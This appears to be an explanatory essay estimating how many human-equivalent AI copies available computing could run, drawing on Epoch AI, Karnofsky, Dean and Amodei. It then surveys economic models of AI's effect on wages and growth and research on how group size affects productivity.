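Token counts also don't measure whether the work was useful. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. At the exchange rates in the table, that is equivalent to adding 11,000 to 350,000 workers. But some of those tokens probably went to failed attempts, or to work nobody would have paid a person to do.

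### Why memory limits the number of workers

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each one the chips must read the model's weights from memory. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. A rack serving a single user could therefore generate at most about 1,150 tokens a second, and its processors would be idle most of the time.

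Operators avoid this waste by serving requests in batches. One pass through the weights can produce the next token for every request in the batch, so each extra request adds little time. In a simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation with 8,000 tokens of input, total output rises until the rack is handling about 870 requests at once, when its processors are fully used. At that point the rack generates around 670,000 tokens a second, almost 600 times as many as for one user.

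Long contexts take away much of this advantage. A model stores intermediate results for all the text in a request to avoid reprocessing it for every new token. For a request of about 8,500 tokens, these take up roughly 280 megabytes. Requests share the weights, but each has its own intermediate results, so the chips have to read 100 sets of them for a batch of 100 requests. Longer contexts also require more arithmetic, because the model relates each token to the ones before it. With 25,000 tokens of input, the processors are already fully occupied at 130 requests. The chips also have to process all the input before they can write the first word of an answer, which is a lot of work for a reply of 1,000 tokens.

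Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs and found that real software reached about 65% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. It reduced its estimates accordingly, so the figures in the table already include these losses.

The long-context figures may be too low because Epoch AI made the simplifying assumption that every request is new, while an agent mostly rereads text it has already processed. SemiAnalysis describes this reuse of earlier text as extremely high. If the results of that earlier processing are still stored, the chips can skip most of the input and spend the time generating output. But storing them uses scarce memory, and the operator has to move them between machines or send each agent back to the machine that holds its results.

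### Reusing the computers that trained the model

The third method asks how many copies a developer could run with the computing it used for training. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay from Holden Karnofsky's blog, contains the best-known version. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used brain estimates to forecast when developers could afford "transformative" AI. He assumed that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s:

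10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at about 5 billion, and more than a thousand times Google's staff.

Karnofsky's two inputs describe a system that arrives early, around 2036, and neither is a central estimate. He assumed that running the system takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and his training budget is about ten times what she expected to be available by then. He chose the inputs to fit together, since a system that arrives early presumably needs less compute to run. He noted that a later arrival would mean more copies.

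Present-day training runs give a much smaller population. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known. With a running cost of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same calculation gives:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 16,000 years

That is 16,000 copies for a year, about 20,000 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure, because the training run is 2,000 times smaller and each copy takes 10 times as much computing to run. Epoch AI found that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release in 2025, training runs would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030.

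An estimate based on GPT-5 puts an hour's software task at 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that rate, the computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough for between 400,000 and 25 million working years of 2,000 hours each. These figures are somewhat too high, because chips usually run closer to their peak speed when training a model than when running it.

Karnofsky's figure is an amount of work, and the number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. *How large of an army could you make with the first 'human-level' AGIs?* calculates the number of copies by assuming that training takes 60 days. Computers that can perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days can run about 96,000 copies at once at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and would finish the 16,000 years of work in 60 days. The essay assumes that running a copy takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times what Karnofsky assumes, and estimates about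 a million copies in 2050, each working at 100 times human speed. Its 80% interval spans three to six orders of magnitude, depending on the year.

This method probably understates how many copies a developer could run, because a company does not use all its chips for one training run. As soon as it finished training a human-equivalent system, it could also run copies on the chips it had been using to serve customers and do other research.

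### More copies or faster copies

The same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, calculated this trade-off for the leading company in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. Dean assumed 1,000 specialised chips of a kind that might exist in 2027, with as much computing power as 100,000 H100s, running a model with 10 trillion weights.

If every chip holds its own instance of the model and handles 440 requests at once, the company gets 440,000 copies that each write 45 tokens a second. If it instead spreads each instance over ten chips and limits it to ten requests, it gets only 1,000 copies, but each writes 1,350 tokens a second. These copies are 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so the extra speed cuts total output to about a fifteenth.

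Dean expected the company to choose something in between, running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. This would use only 6% of the company's computing power. The forecast's summary gives a higher final figure of a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

A copy that writes 430 tokens a second is writing about 50 times as fast as a person thinks, since Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 8 tokens a second. But it may not work 50 times as fast. If it used as many tokens as GPT-5 does on METR's tasks, it would finish a task that takes a person an hour in 4 to 39 minutes, which is 1.5 to 15 times as fast. At 35 tokens a second, Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell chips, the same task would take between 48 minutes and 8 hours.

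In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 a developer could use its training computers to run millions of copies of an AI model at 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reports that he compares these copies to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Five million copies running at ten times human speed would do as many hours of thinking as 50 million people working without a break.

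Whether there will be enough hardware to run one million copies at ten times human speed depends on how much computing an hour of work takes. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each person's worth of thinking, the copies would need 10 million H100s running at their peak, half of everything sold by the end of 2025. At the rate used in Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers, they would need about 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. It was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, so on this trend one site would reach 2 million in early 2027.

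The bottom of Amodei's range is therefore plausible for work like METR's software tasks, but the top is much harder to reach. Running a million copies at 100 times human speed would take about 20 million H100-equivalents at the same rate, and more in practice because fast copies use chips less efficiently.

Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software a copy is using, may respond too slowly for the copy to work at full speed. If a programmer spends a fifth of the day waiting for tests, a copy that thinks 100 times as fast but waits just as long would finish the day's work less than five times as fast. An operator can make better use of the chips by giving them to other copies during the wait, which favours running more copies over running each one faster.

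### How fast the numbers are growing

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the Blackwell estimate would grow from 5 million workers at the end of 2025 to 5 billion, the world's working-age population, in the middle of 2031. If it started from 650 million, it would reach 5 billion in 2027. A tenfold error in the starting count would shift the date by less than two years. These workers could still do only the tasks that a model like Kimi K2.6 can do.

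Epoch AI's more recent figures show that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to the same pace, and the two dates will move to 2033 and early 2028. But newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic, which helps agents most. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

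Dean's hardware forecast has been fairly accurate so far. In April 2025 it projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million. It projects 40 million for the end of 2026 and 100 million for the end of 2027.

This pace will become difficult to finance. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The leading developers have grown faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power, for example, grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Once these developers use most of the supply, sustaining fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

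## What would cheap human-equivalent workers do to wages and output?

Cheap human-equivalent workers would hold down the wages of people who do the same tasks, and could raise the wages of people who do other tasks. Their effect on total output depends mostly on how much of the economy's work they can do. Estimates of that effect vary widely between economic models. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 in one model, while in another, on its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how soon machines could take over the last tasks that only people can do.

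### The ceiling on wages

If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for c dollars, including hardware rent, failed attempts and checking, an employer has no financial reason to pay a person more than c for the same work. If a program needed one H100 to match a person and other costs were small, pay for that person's work could not stay far above $3 an hour at November 2026 rents.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) explained how copying would push pay down to this level. His workers are "uploads", emulations of particular people's brains. In his main example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer decides whether to be copied. The copy could buy its hardware with a loan, so she agrees if its wages would cover the loan and a life it would consider worth living. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, which lowers their pay, and copying continues until pay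 is close to the lowest wage that any capable upload lawyer will accept. The result would be the same even if most uploads refused to be copied, as long as a few agreed and could not conspire to keep their wages up.

The owners of today's AI models, not the models themselves, set the price of the models' work, and competition between owners pushes it towards the cost of running the hardware. But if only one company had a capable model, it could charge slightly less than a human worker's wage and keep what was left after running costs. Hanson expected something similar among uploads, where families of copies might limit their own numbers to keep prices up and might charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover the cost of training.

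Hanson also expected total wealth to rise while wages fell. People who owned shares in the companies that financed the uploads could stop working and still get richer, but people whose only asset was their labour would lose. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, describes such a society in detail, with most uploads earning little more than they cost to run.

### When machines replace people and when they help them

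For two centuries machines have mostly raised wages, which seems to contradict the argument about the ceiling. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reconciles the two by arguing that a machine replaces the person whose job it takes but makes every other job more valuable. A business gets more from a good salesperson, for example, when its factory runs well. Horses went through both effects, as better carriages made them more useful and cars later replaced them.

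In Hanson's simplest model, wages rise with output per person while computers are too expensive to do people's jobs. Once machine workers are cheap enough, investors build them until one more would only just repay its cost. From then on, wages fall as fast as the price of computers.

Hanson chose values he considered conservative. The general level of technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. In his model, the economy grows by 4.3% a year before machine workers arrive and by 45% a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. If computer prices instead halved every 2.46 years, the slower rate that Epoch AI found for GPUs, his formula would give growth of about 37% a year.

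Wages need not fall if people insist on human service for some things. Hanson found that if human-only jobs kept a fifth of labour's original share of output, the economy would still double every 27 months and wages would rise with it. Wages could also keep rising if people had an ever greater advantage over machines in the last remaining jobs.

Machines could quickly go from helping workers to replacing them. In a version of his model with many types of job, Hanson supposed that people's advantage over computers was three times as large in jobs that were fairly hard to automate as in jobs that were fairly easy. With computer prices halving every two years and output per person growing by 22% a year, machines would go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years.

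### Why computing might not stay cheap

The $3 ceiling would probably not hold, because the rent on a chip would rise once the chip could do a person's job. Suppose a developer released a program tomorrow that did a $20-an-hour job on one H100. Employers could save $17 an hour by renting a chip for $3, so they would bid against one another until the rent approached $20. Chipmakers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, while about 5 billion people are of working age, so the program would at first make chip owners much richer and leave most wages almost unchanged.

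More efficient software would push the rent higher. If the program needed only a tenth of a chip, each H100 could replace ten workers, and its rent could approach $200 an hour. A machine worker would still cost about $20 an hour until there were enough chips to replace most of the people doing that job. A low price measured before the software exists may therefore disappear as soon as the software arrives.

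*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens when a large group of tasks suddenly becomes possible to automate, but only with scarce computing hardware. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can.) At first, each unit of computing earns as much as the worker it replaces. All new investment goes into computing, and wages fall as more of it is added. Once machines do all the tasks in the group and the displaced workers have moved to other work, further investment raises wages again, while the return on computing falls sharply until it matches the return on other equipment.

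Chip rents stay high only while chips are scarce. If the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, there would be one for every working-age person after about five years. The rise in H100 rents during 2026 fits this mechanism, but it doesn't show that rents were close to the wages of the people whose work the chips did.

### If machines could do all the work

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) examines long-run wages, assuming that computing grows without limit and that every kind of work, including physical and social work, can eventually be done with some finite amount of it. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

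He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Supplementary work, such as live performance, can stay at the same level without limiting growth. Machines eventually do every type of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

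If all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's economy ends up with a very simple formula:

output = A × (Q + H)

In Restrepo's model, people and computers make each other more productive before AGI. After AGI, human work just adds to what computers produce. A person's wage then equals what the computing needed to replace that person would produce, so it stays positive but stops growing, while output keeps growing as fast as the stock of computing. If machines also do the research, the output from each unit of computing keeps rising too, although Restrepo still finds that growth does not become infinite.

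Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows. If replacing each of 5 billion people took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, H would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 250 times the combined speed of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If Q started at that combined speed and tripled every year, labour's share would fall to half after about five years and to 1% after a little over nine. If replacing a person took 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, reaching half would take more than eleven years. These periods start when machines can do everything, and nobody knows when that will be.

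Restrepo's most surprising result is that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If some workers moved to a separate zone and produced everything the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if the market already uses everyone as productively as it can. But this holds only for workers as a group, and someone with a rare skill could lose a great deal when a machine learned it.

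The argument also fails if production needs anything scarce besides labour and computing. The people in the separate zone would have to buy land and energy at prices that the AGI economy had bid up. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that the combined income from labour and those other resources would still rise. That helps people who own land more than people who rent it.

Others dispute whether machines would ever take over all the bottlenecks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from Moravec's observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, can take far more computing than mathematics. If some essential physical work takes enough computing to automate, people would keep doing it for a long time, and labour would keep a share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of having people check machines' work limits growth even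 when the work itself is almost free. Restrepo's assumptions rule out both obstacles in the long run, so the disagreement is about how long that takes and whether computing alone is enough to remove them.

### Wages can collapse before the last job goes

Korinek and Suh's main model has less reassuring results for wages, because people in it already work with capital, meaning machines and other equipment. Tasks differ in how much computing they need, and capital can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. People can do any task. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can add to output.

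As machines take over tasks, displaced people move to the ones that remain. Wages rise at first because the economy gets more productive. Eventually there are more people than the remaining tasks need, and the extra people have to compete with machines for tasks that machines can do. Everyone then earns what a machine would. With the model's starting amount of capital, this would happen once machines could do about 82% of tasks, and pay would fall to a little over a third of its starting level. Building more capital postpones the fall, so wages depend on how quickly investment adds capital compared with how quickly tasks are automated.

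Korinek and Suh simulated four versions:

| Scenario | What happens to automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | grows about 2% a year | keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | machines can do everything within 20 years | growth reaches 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | machines can do everything within 5 years | growth takes off sooner | collapse after about 3 years |
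| Bout of automation | a sudden burst, then slow progress on a long tail of hard tasks | follows the burst, then slower automation | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Workers as a group don't lose from AGI in Restrepo's model, but they do in Korinek and Suh's. The difference comes from capital. In Restrepo's model, the economy before AGI ran on labour alone, so workers could return to it. In Korinek and Suh's, they would need to rent equipment to do that, and the rent would be about three times as high once the equipment could do almost any job. Korinek and Suh's model is closer to an ordinary office or factory, where people use equipment to work.

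Faster innovation could raise wages again after a collapse, because even a worker who earns no more than a machine benefits when machines become more productive. A government could also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this keeps wages growing, but the economy gives up a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it.

### What a bottleneck does to output

Suppose an economy has two equally important kinds of work, desk work and physical work, and machines can do only the first. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use more of one input when they are short of another. An elasticity of zero means fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At an elasticity of 0.5, with M units of desk work and H units of physical work:

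output = 2 ÷ (1/M + 1/H)

With one unit each of desk work and physical work, output is 1. Doubling the desk work raises output to 1.33, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.82. Output never reaches 2, however many machines the economy adds, because there is still only one unit of physical work.

Physical workers' pay approaches four times its original level because their work now limits output. Desk work's share of income falls from half to almost nothing. A vast number of human-equivalent desk workers would therefore at most double the economy, and most of the income would go to people whose jobs the machines couldn't do.

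Output depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, output in this example is the square root of M × H, so a hundred times as much desk work gives ten times the output, and there is no ceiling. Hanson's simplest model multiplies its inputs in this way, which is one reason it gives such fast growth. Young (2025) estimates the elasticity between labour and capital at around 0.4 to 0.5.

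People can also change jobs. If desk workers moved into physical work, the economy would have two units of physical work instead of one, and output could quadruple. The table extends this to an economy with many equally important tasks, again at an elasticity of 0.5. It shows the most that output could grow if machines did unlimited amounts of some tasks.

| Share of tasks machines do | Most output can grow if people stay in their old tasks | Most output can grow if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
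|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The right-hand column assumes that anyone can do any of the remaining tasks equally well, so real gains would fall between the two columns. Most of the increase comes near the end. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks multiplies the limit by 10 or 100, while the first 30% of tasks at most doubles output. Both sides of the debate about growth can accept this table, but they disagree about how quickly the economy would move down it.

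### Why growth might explode

Throughout history, people have been the one essential input that investment could not quickly increase. A profitable company can build a second factory within a few years, but an economy can't double its workforce that fast. If machines can do all the work, that limit disappears, because more output pays for more machines, which produce more output.

Korinek and Suh's 18% growth comes from this loop and does not depend on further inventions. In their final economy, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, or 50%. Subtracting 10% for wear and 4% for savers' preference to consume now leaves 36%. Savers also prefer fairly steady consumption, which in the model halves this to 18%.

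Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), adds the cost of developing the AI. Investment buys computing, some of which trains AI, and more training computing lets AI do more kinds of task. The rest runs digital workers, and part of their output funds the next round of investment. A planner chooses how much to invest to make households as well off as possible over time.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth in the GATE model could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual definition of "explosive", required automating 50% to 70% of tasks. These results surprised them because GATE includes bottlenecks, with a setting that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6.

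Growth can reach 20% a year early in automation, even if automating only some tasks puts a low limit on output. At GATE's elasticity, unlimited machine labour in 30% of equally important tasks could multiply the total labour input by about 2.5, if everyone moved to the other tasks. An economy growing by 20% a year would grow that much in about five years, and machines would then have to take over more tasks for that growth to continue. This calculation leaves out changes in other capital.

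Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and that displaced workers do not move to other tasks. Growth in the model was still 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and it became explosive around full automation.

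The strongest reason to distrust GATE is its forecasts. GATE's recommended AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, when actual spending was still below $1 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho considered the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE also assumes that digital workers can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. But it leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and including that progress would make growth faster. Its creators recommend using it to understand how its parts interact, and don't treat its numbers as precise predictions.

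Even a smaller effect would be large by historical standards. RAND, a research organisation, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can fully replace them. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher where AI could replace people, and the median difference was about 2.6 points. RAND treats these figures as an upper bound because the comparison assumes that fully autonomous AI works safely, which nobody has shown.

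### Why growth might stay slow

Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in 2019 that even endless automation need not speed up growth, because the tasks that machines do well become cheap and account for less of the economy's value. Growth then depends on the tasks that improve slowly. They also found that growth could explode if machines completely took over the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tested this idea against American history. Their model treats tasks as "weak links", so a shortage of one limits the value of all the others. They estimated that machines' productivity at a given task has improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, and improving machines at tasks they already do helps much less.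 If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, the American private sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and income in the equations becomes infinite around 2060. That still takes more than thirty years because the last weak links have to be automated first. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concluded that machines would have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth sped up much.

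These results are sensitive to some shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks businesses automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call "heroic". The paper is also preliminary, and its numbers may change.

The more fundamental objection is that the past may be a poor guide to machines that can do a person's whole job. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that the model applies new ideas to every task in the same general way, whereas companies would concentrate on the bottlenecks because relieving them is most profitable. If a shortage of electricians were holding back the whole economy, anyone who could build a robot electrician would make a fortune. The essay also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that investment can increase, which would directly relieve the shortage of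 human labour. It doesn't model these changes, so it can't show how much faster growth would be.

High prices also don't guarantee that a shortage will end. A shortage of electricians would attract research into robots, but the robots might still take decades, and training better models cannot remove some limits. In one simulation, Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that received 10% of income. Wages peaked after about 10 years and fell to the return on capital after 25, even though there were always tasks that machines could not do. Growth eventually stopped. Slow growth therefore doesn't always protect workers, because the scarce input may be something they don't own rather than their labour.

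### Has cheaper cognitive work raised output so far?

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over that period, computing became far cheaper, but American growth stayed at about 2% a year. This is good evidence that a vast supply of one input can have a modest effect on output. It is weaker evidence about human-equivalent workers, because for most of that time computers could do only narrow tasks and needed people for nearly all the work around those tasks.

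Software development gives a more direct test, because AI can now do much of the central task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. In the two-input example, a 180% increase in desk work, to 2.8 times the original amount, would raise output by 47%, so a 30% gain is about what one would expect if coding were somewhat less than half of the work behind a release. The comparison is rough because 180% is the top of the measured range.

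The study also doesn't show how large the effect will be later. Companies may take years to reorganise around cheap code, as they have with other technologies, and some of the new code may be for unfinished products. Forecasts for the next decade differ for similar reasons. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts it at 0.7. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by about 1% on the first estimate and 7% on the second.

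If review and testing are holding back releases, AI systems that can do those jobs would remove that delay. The flat downloads are harder to explain by delay alone, because downloads also depend on how much new software people want and have time to use, which adding programmers does not change.

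## How much more can a large group of people do than one person?

The last step of the price argument is that many human-equivalent machines would together achieve more than human groups do. How hard it would be for them to do so depends on how much people gain by working together, which varies greatly with the kind of work. A thousand fruit pickers harvest about a thousand times as much as one, but a thousand mathematicians don't finish a proof a thousand times as fast.

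### How individual contributions combine

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' work combines. *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022), a study of team performance, gives examples of his types. In an additive task, such as tug of war, the members' efforts add up. In a disjunctive task, such as proving a theorem, the group does as well as its best member, because one correct proof is enough. In a conjunctive task, such as an assembly line, the group does only as well as its weakest member.

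The table shows how group size affects each type in the ideal case, assuming each mathematician has a 5% chance of finding the proof and each assembly worker completes a step correctly 99% of the time.

| Task | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: total pull on a rope | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Disjunctive: chance that someone finds the proof | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
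| Conjunctive: chance of a product with no faults | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |

Adding mathematicians beyond the first hundred contributes almost nothing to the search for this proof, though the extra ones could work on other theorems. If the proof is beyond everyone's ability, the 5% becomes zero, and a larger group doesn't help. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) describes an experiment by Shaw (1932) in which groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, but nobody solved the last two. Factories avoid the outcome in the bottom row by inspecting the work between steps, which takes time.

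Steiner called the ideal result a group's potential productivity. Real groups fall short because of what he called process losses, which include reduced effort and the time lost and errors made in coordinating. The French engineer Max Ringelmann reported in 1913 that eight men pulling a rope together produced only about half the total force of their separate pulls. Later experiments showed that part of the loss came from poor timing and part from people trying less hard.

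Groups can also average their members' judgements. Gordon (1924) found that group averages estimated an object's weight more accurately than individuals did, and that larger groups did better. If members' errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it takes 100 people to cut it to a tenth and 10,000 to cut it to a hundredth. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the members share.

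### Steps that have to wait

Even a perfectly organised group can't finish some jobs quickly, because part of the work has to happen in order. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967, and it applies equally to people. If a share s of the job is sequential and N workers split the rest evenly:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

When 5% of a job is sequential, ten workers finish it 6.9 times as fast as one worker, 100 workers 16.8 times as fast, and 1,000 workers 19.6 times as fast. No number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential part alone takes a twentieth of the original time. A job like this that takes one person a year would still take 18 days if all of humanity helped.

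Amdahl's limit applies to a job of fixed size. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems. If 1,000 workers spend 95% of their time working in parallel and 5% waiting while one of them does the sequential steps, they do about 950 times as much work as one person would in the same time. Large groups are therefore better at doing more work than at finishing a given job sooner. AI Impacts gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one therapist but can't cure one patient in a tenth of the time.

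### The cost of keeping everyone informed

Amdahl's formula assumes that communication takes no time. If everyone in a group of n people has to deal with everyone else, the group has n(n − 1)/2 links to maintain. That is 3 links for 3 people, 45 for 10 and 499,500 for 1,000. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain his observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers also have to learn the project from colleagues who are already too busy.

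Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week, and each link takes up half an hour of both people's time. The group's remaining hours are:

n × (40 − 0.5 × (n − 1))

This total peaks at around 40 people, who have time left to do the work of about 20. With 81 people, communication takes up all 40 hours and nobody gets anything done.

Large organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If each person except the head reports to one manager, 1,000 people need only 999 links. But messages then have to go through more people. If each manager supervises ten people and there are a million workers at the bottom, a message between two workers may pass through 11 managers, any of whom may delay or misunderstand it.

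Brooks also saw why companies build large teams anyway. The large OS/360 team wasted a great deal of effort, but it finished sooner than a small team would have. The project took about 5,000 person-years. Brooks calculated that ten programmers would have needed ten years, even if talent made them seven times as productive and easier communication multiplied that by seven again.

### Do groups beat their best member?

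Psychologists often compare an interacting group to the same number of people working alone. This separates the benefit of working together from the benefit of having more people.

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues asked people to assign students to rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and some students could not live together or next to each other. A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers first tested 1,200 people individually, then randomly assigned 828 of them to work alone or in groups of three that could chat by text.

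The groups found better solutions than an average individual, but slightly worse ones than the best of three individuals, judged by first-round scores. Groups scored more points per minute than the most efficient individual on the most complex version, but fewer on simple versions.

The difference arose because working in a group added a roughly fixed amount of time. At every level of complexity, groups spent extra time exploring after they had found their best solution, and then more time agreeing to submit an answer. The time they saved in finding a good solution grew with complexity, until it exceeded the time added. Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

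However, the researchers measured efficiency by elapsed time, and three people working for a minute use three minutes of labour. An employer who pays by the hour might still do better to give the job to the best individual.

In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results hold for other kinds of work. They gave 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity, to 1,231 people working alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the experimental conditions, but beat the best of an equal number of individuals in only 26%. Group performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better.

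The best predictor of a group's success was whether people could verify the answer. Groups did well at making words from a set of letters, because anyone can recognise a word. They had no such advantage over the best individual at writing advertisements, and moral dilemmas were among their worst tasks. Groups also did better when they could divide the task into separate parts. Graf-Drasch and colleagues (2022) had similarly found collective intelligence only on well-structured tasks across 21 earlier studies. Complexity didn't always favour groups, which did worse relative to individuals as the game Whac-a-Mole got harder.

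Some of the groups' successes were small for the number of people involved. When asked to think of ways to categorise food, groups had 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three equally productive people working separately could have had up to three times as many, and six people up to six times. Taylor and Faust (1952) found that groups did better than individuals at twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

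These experiments used small groups working on short tasks, so they may understate what established teams can do. AI Impacts cites a 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues in which groups that had worked together before detected deception better than newly formed groups. How a group makes decisions matters too. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments in which identifying the best member and building on that person's work most helped groups to outperform that member.

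### Are some groups more intelligent in general?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming tasks to 699 people in 192 groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first of the two studies, a single factor, which they called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores.

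The c factor was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence in a group. It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking more equally.

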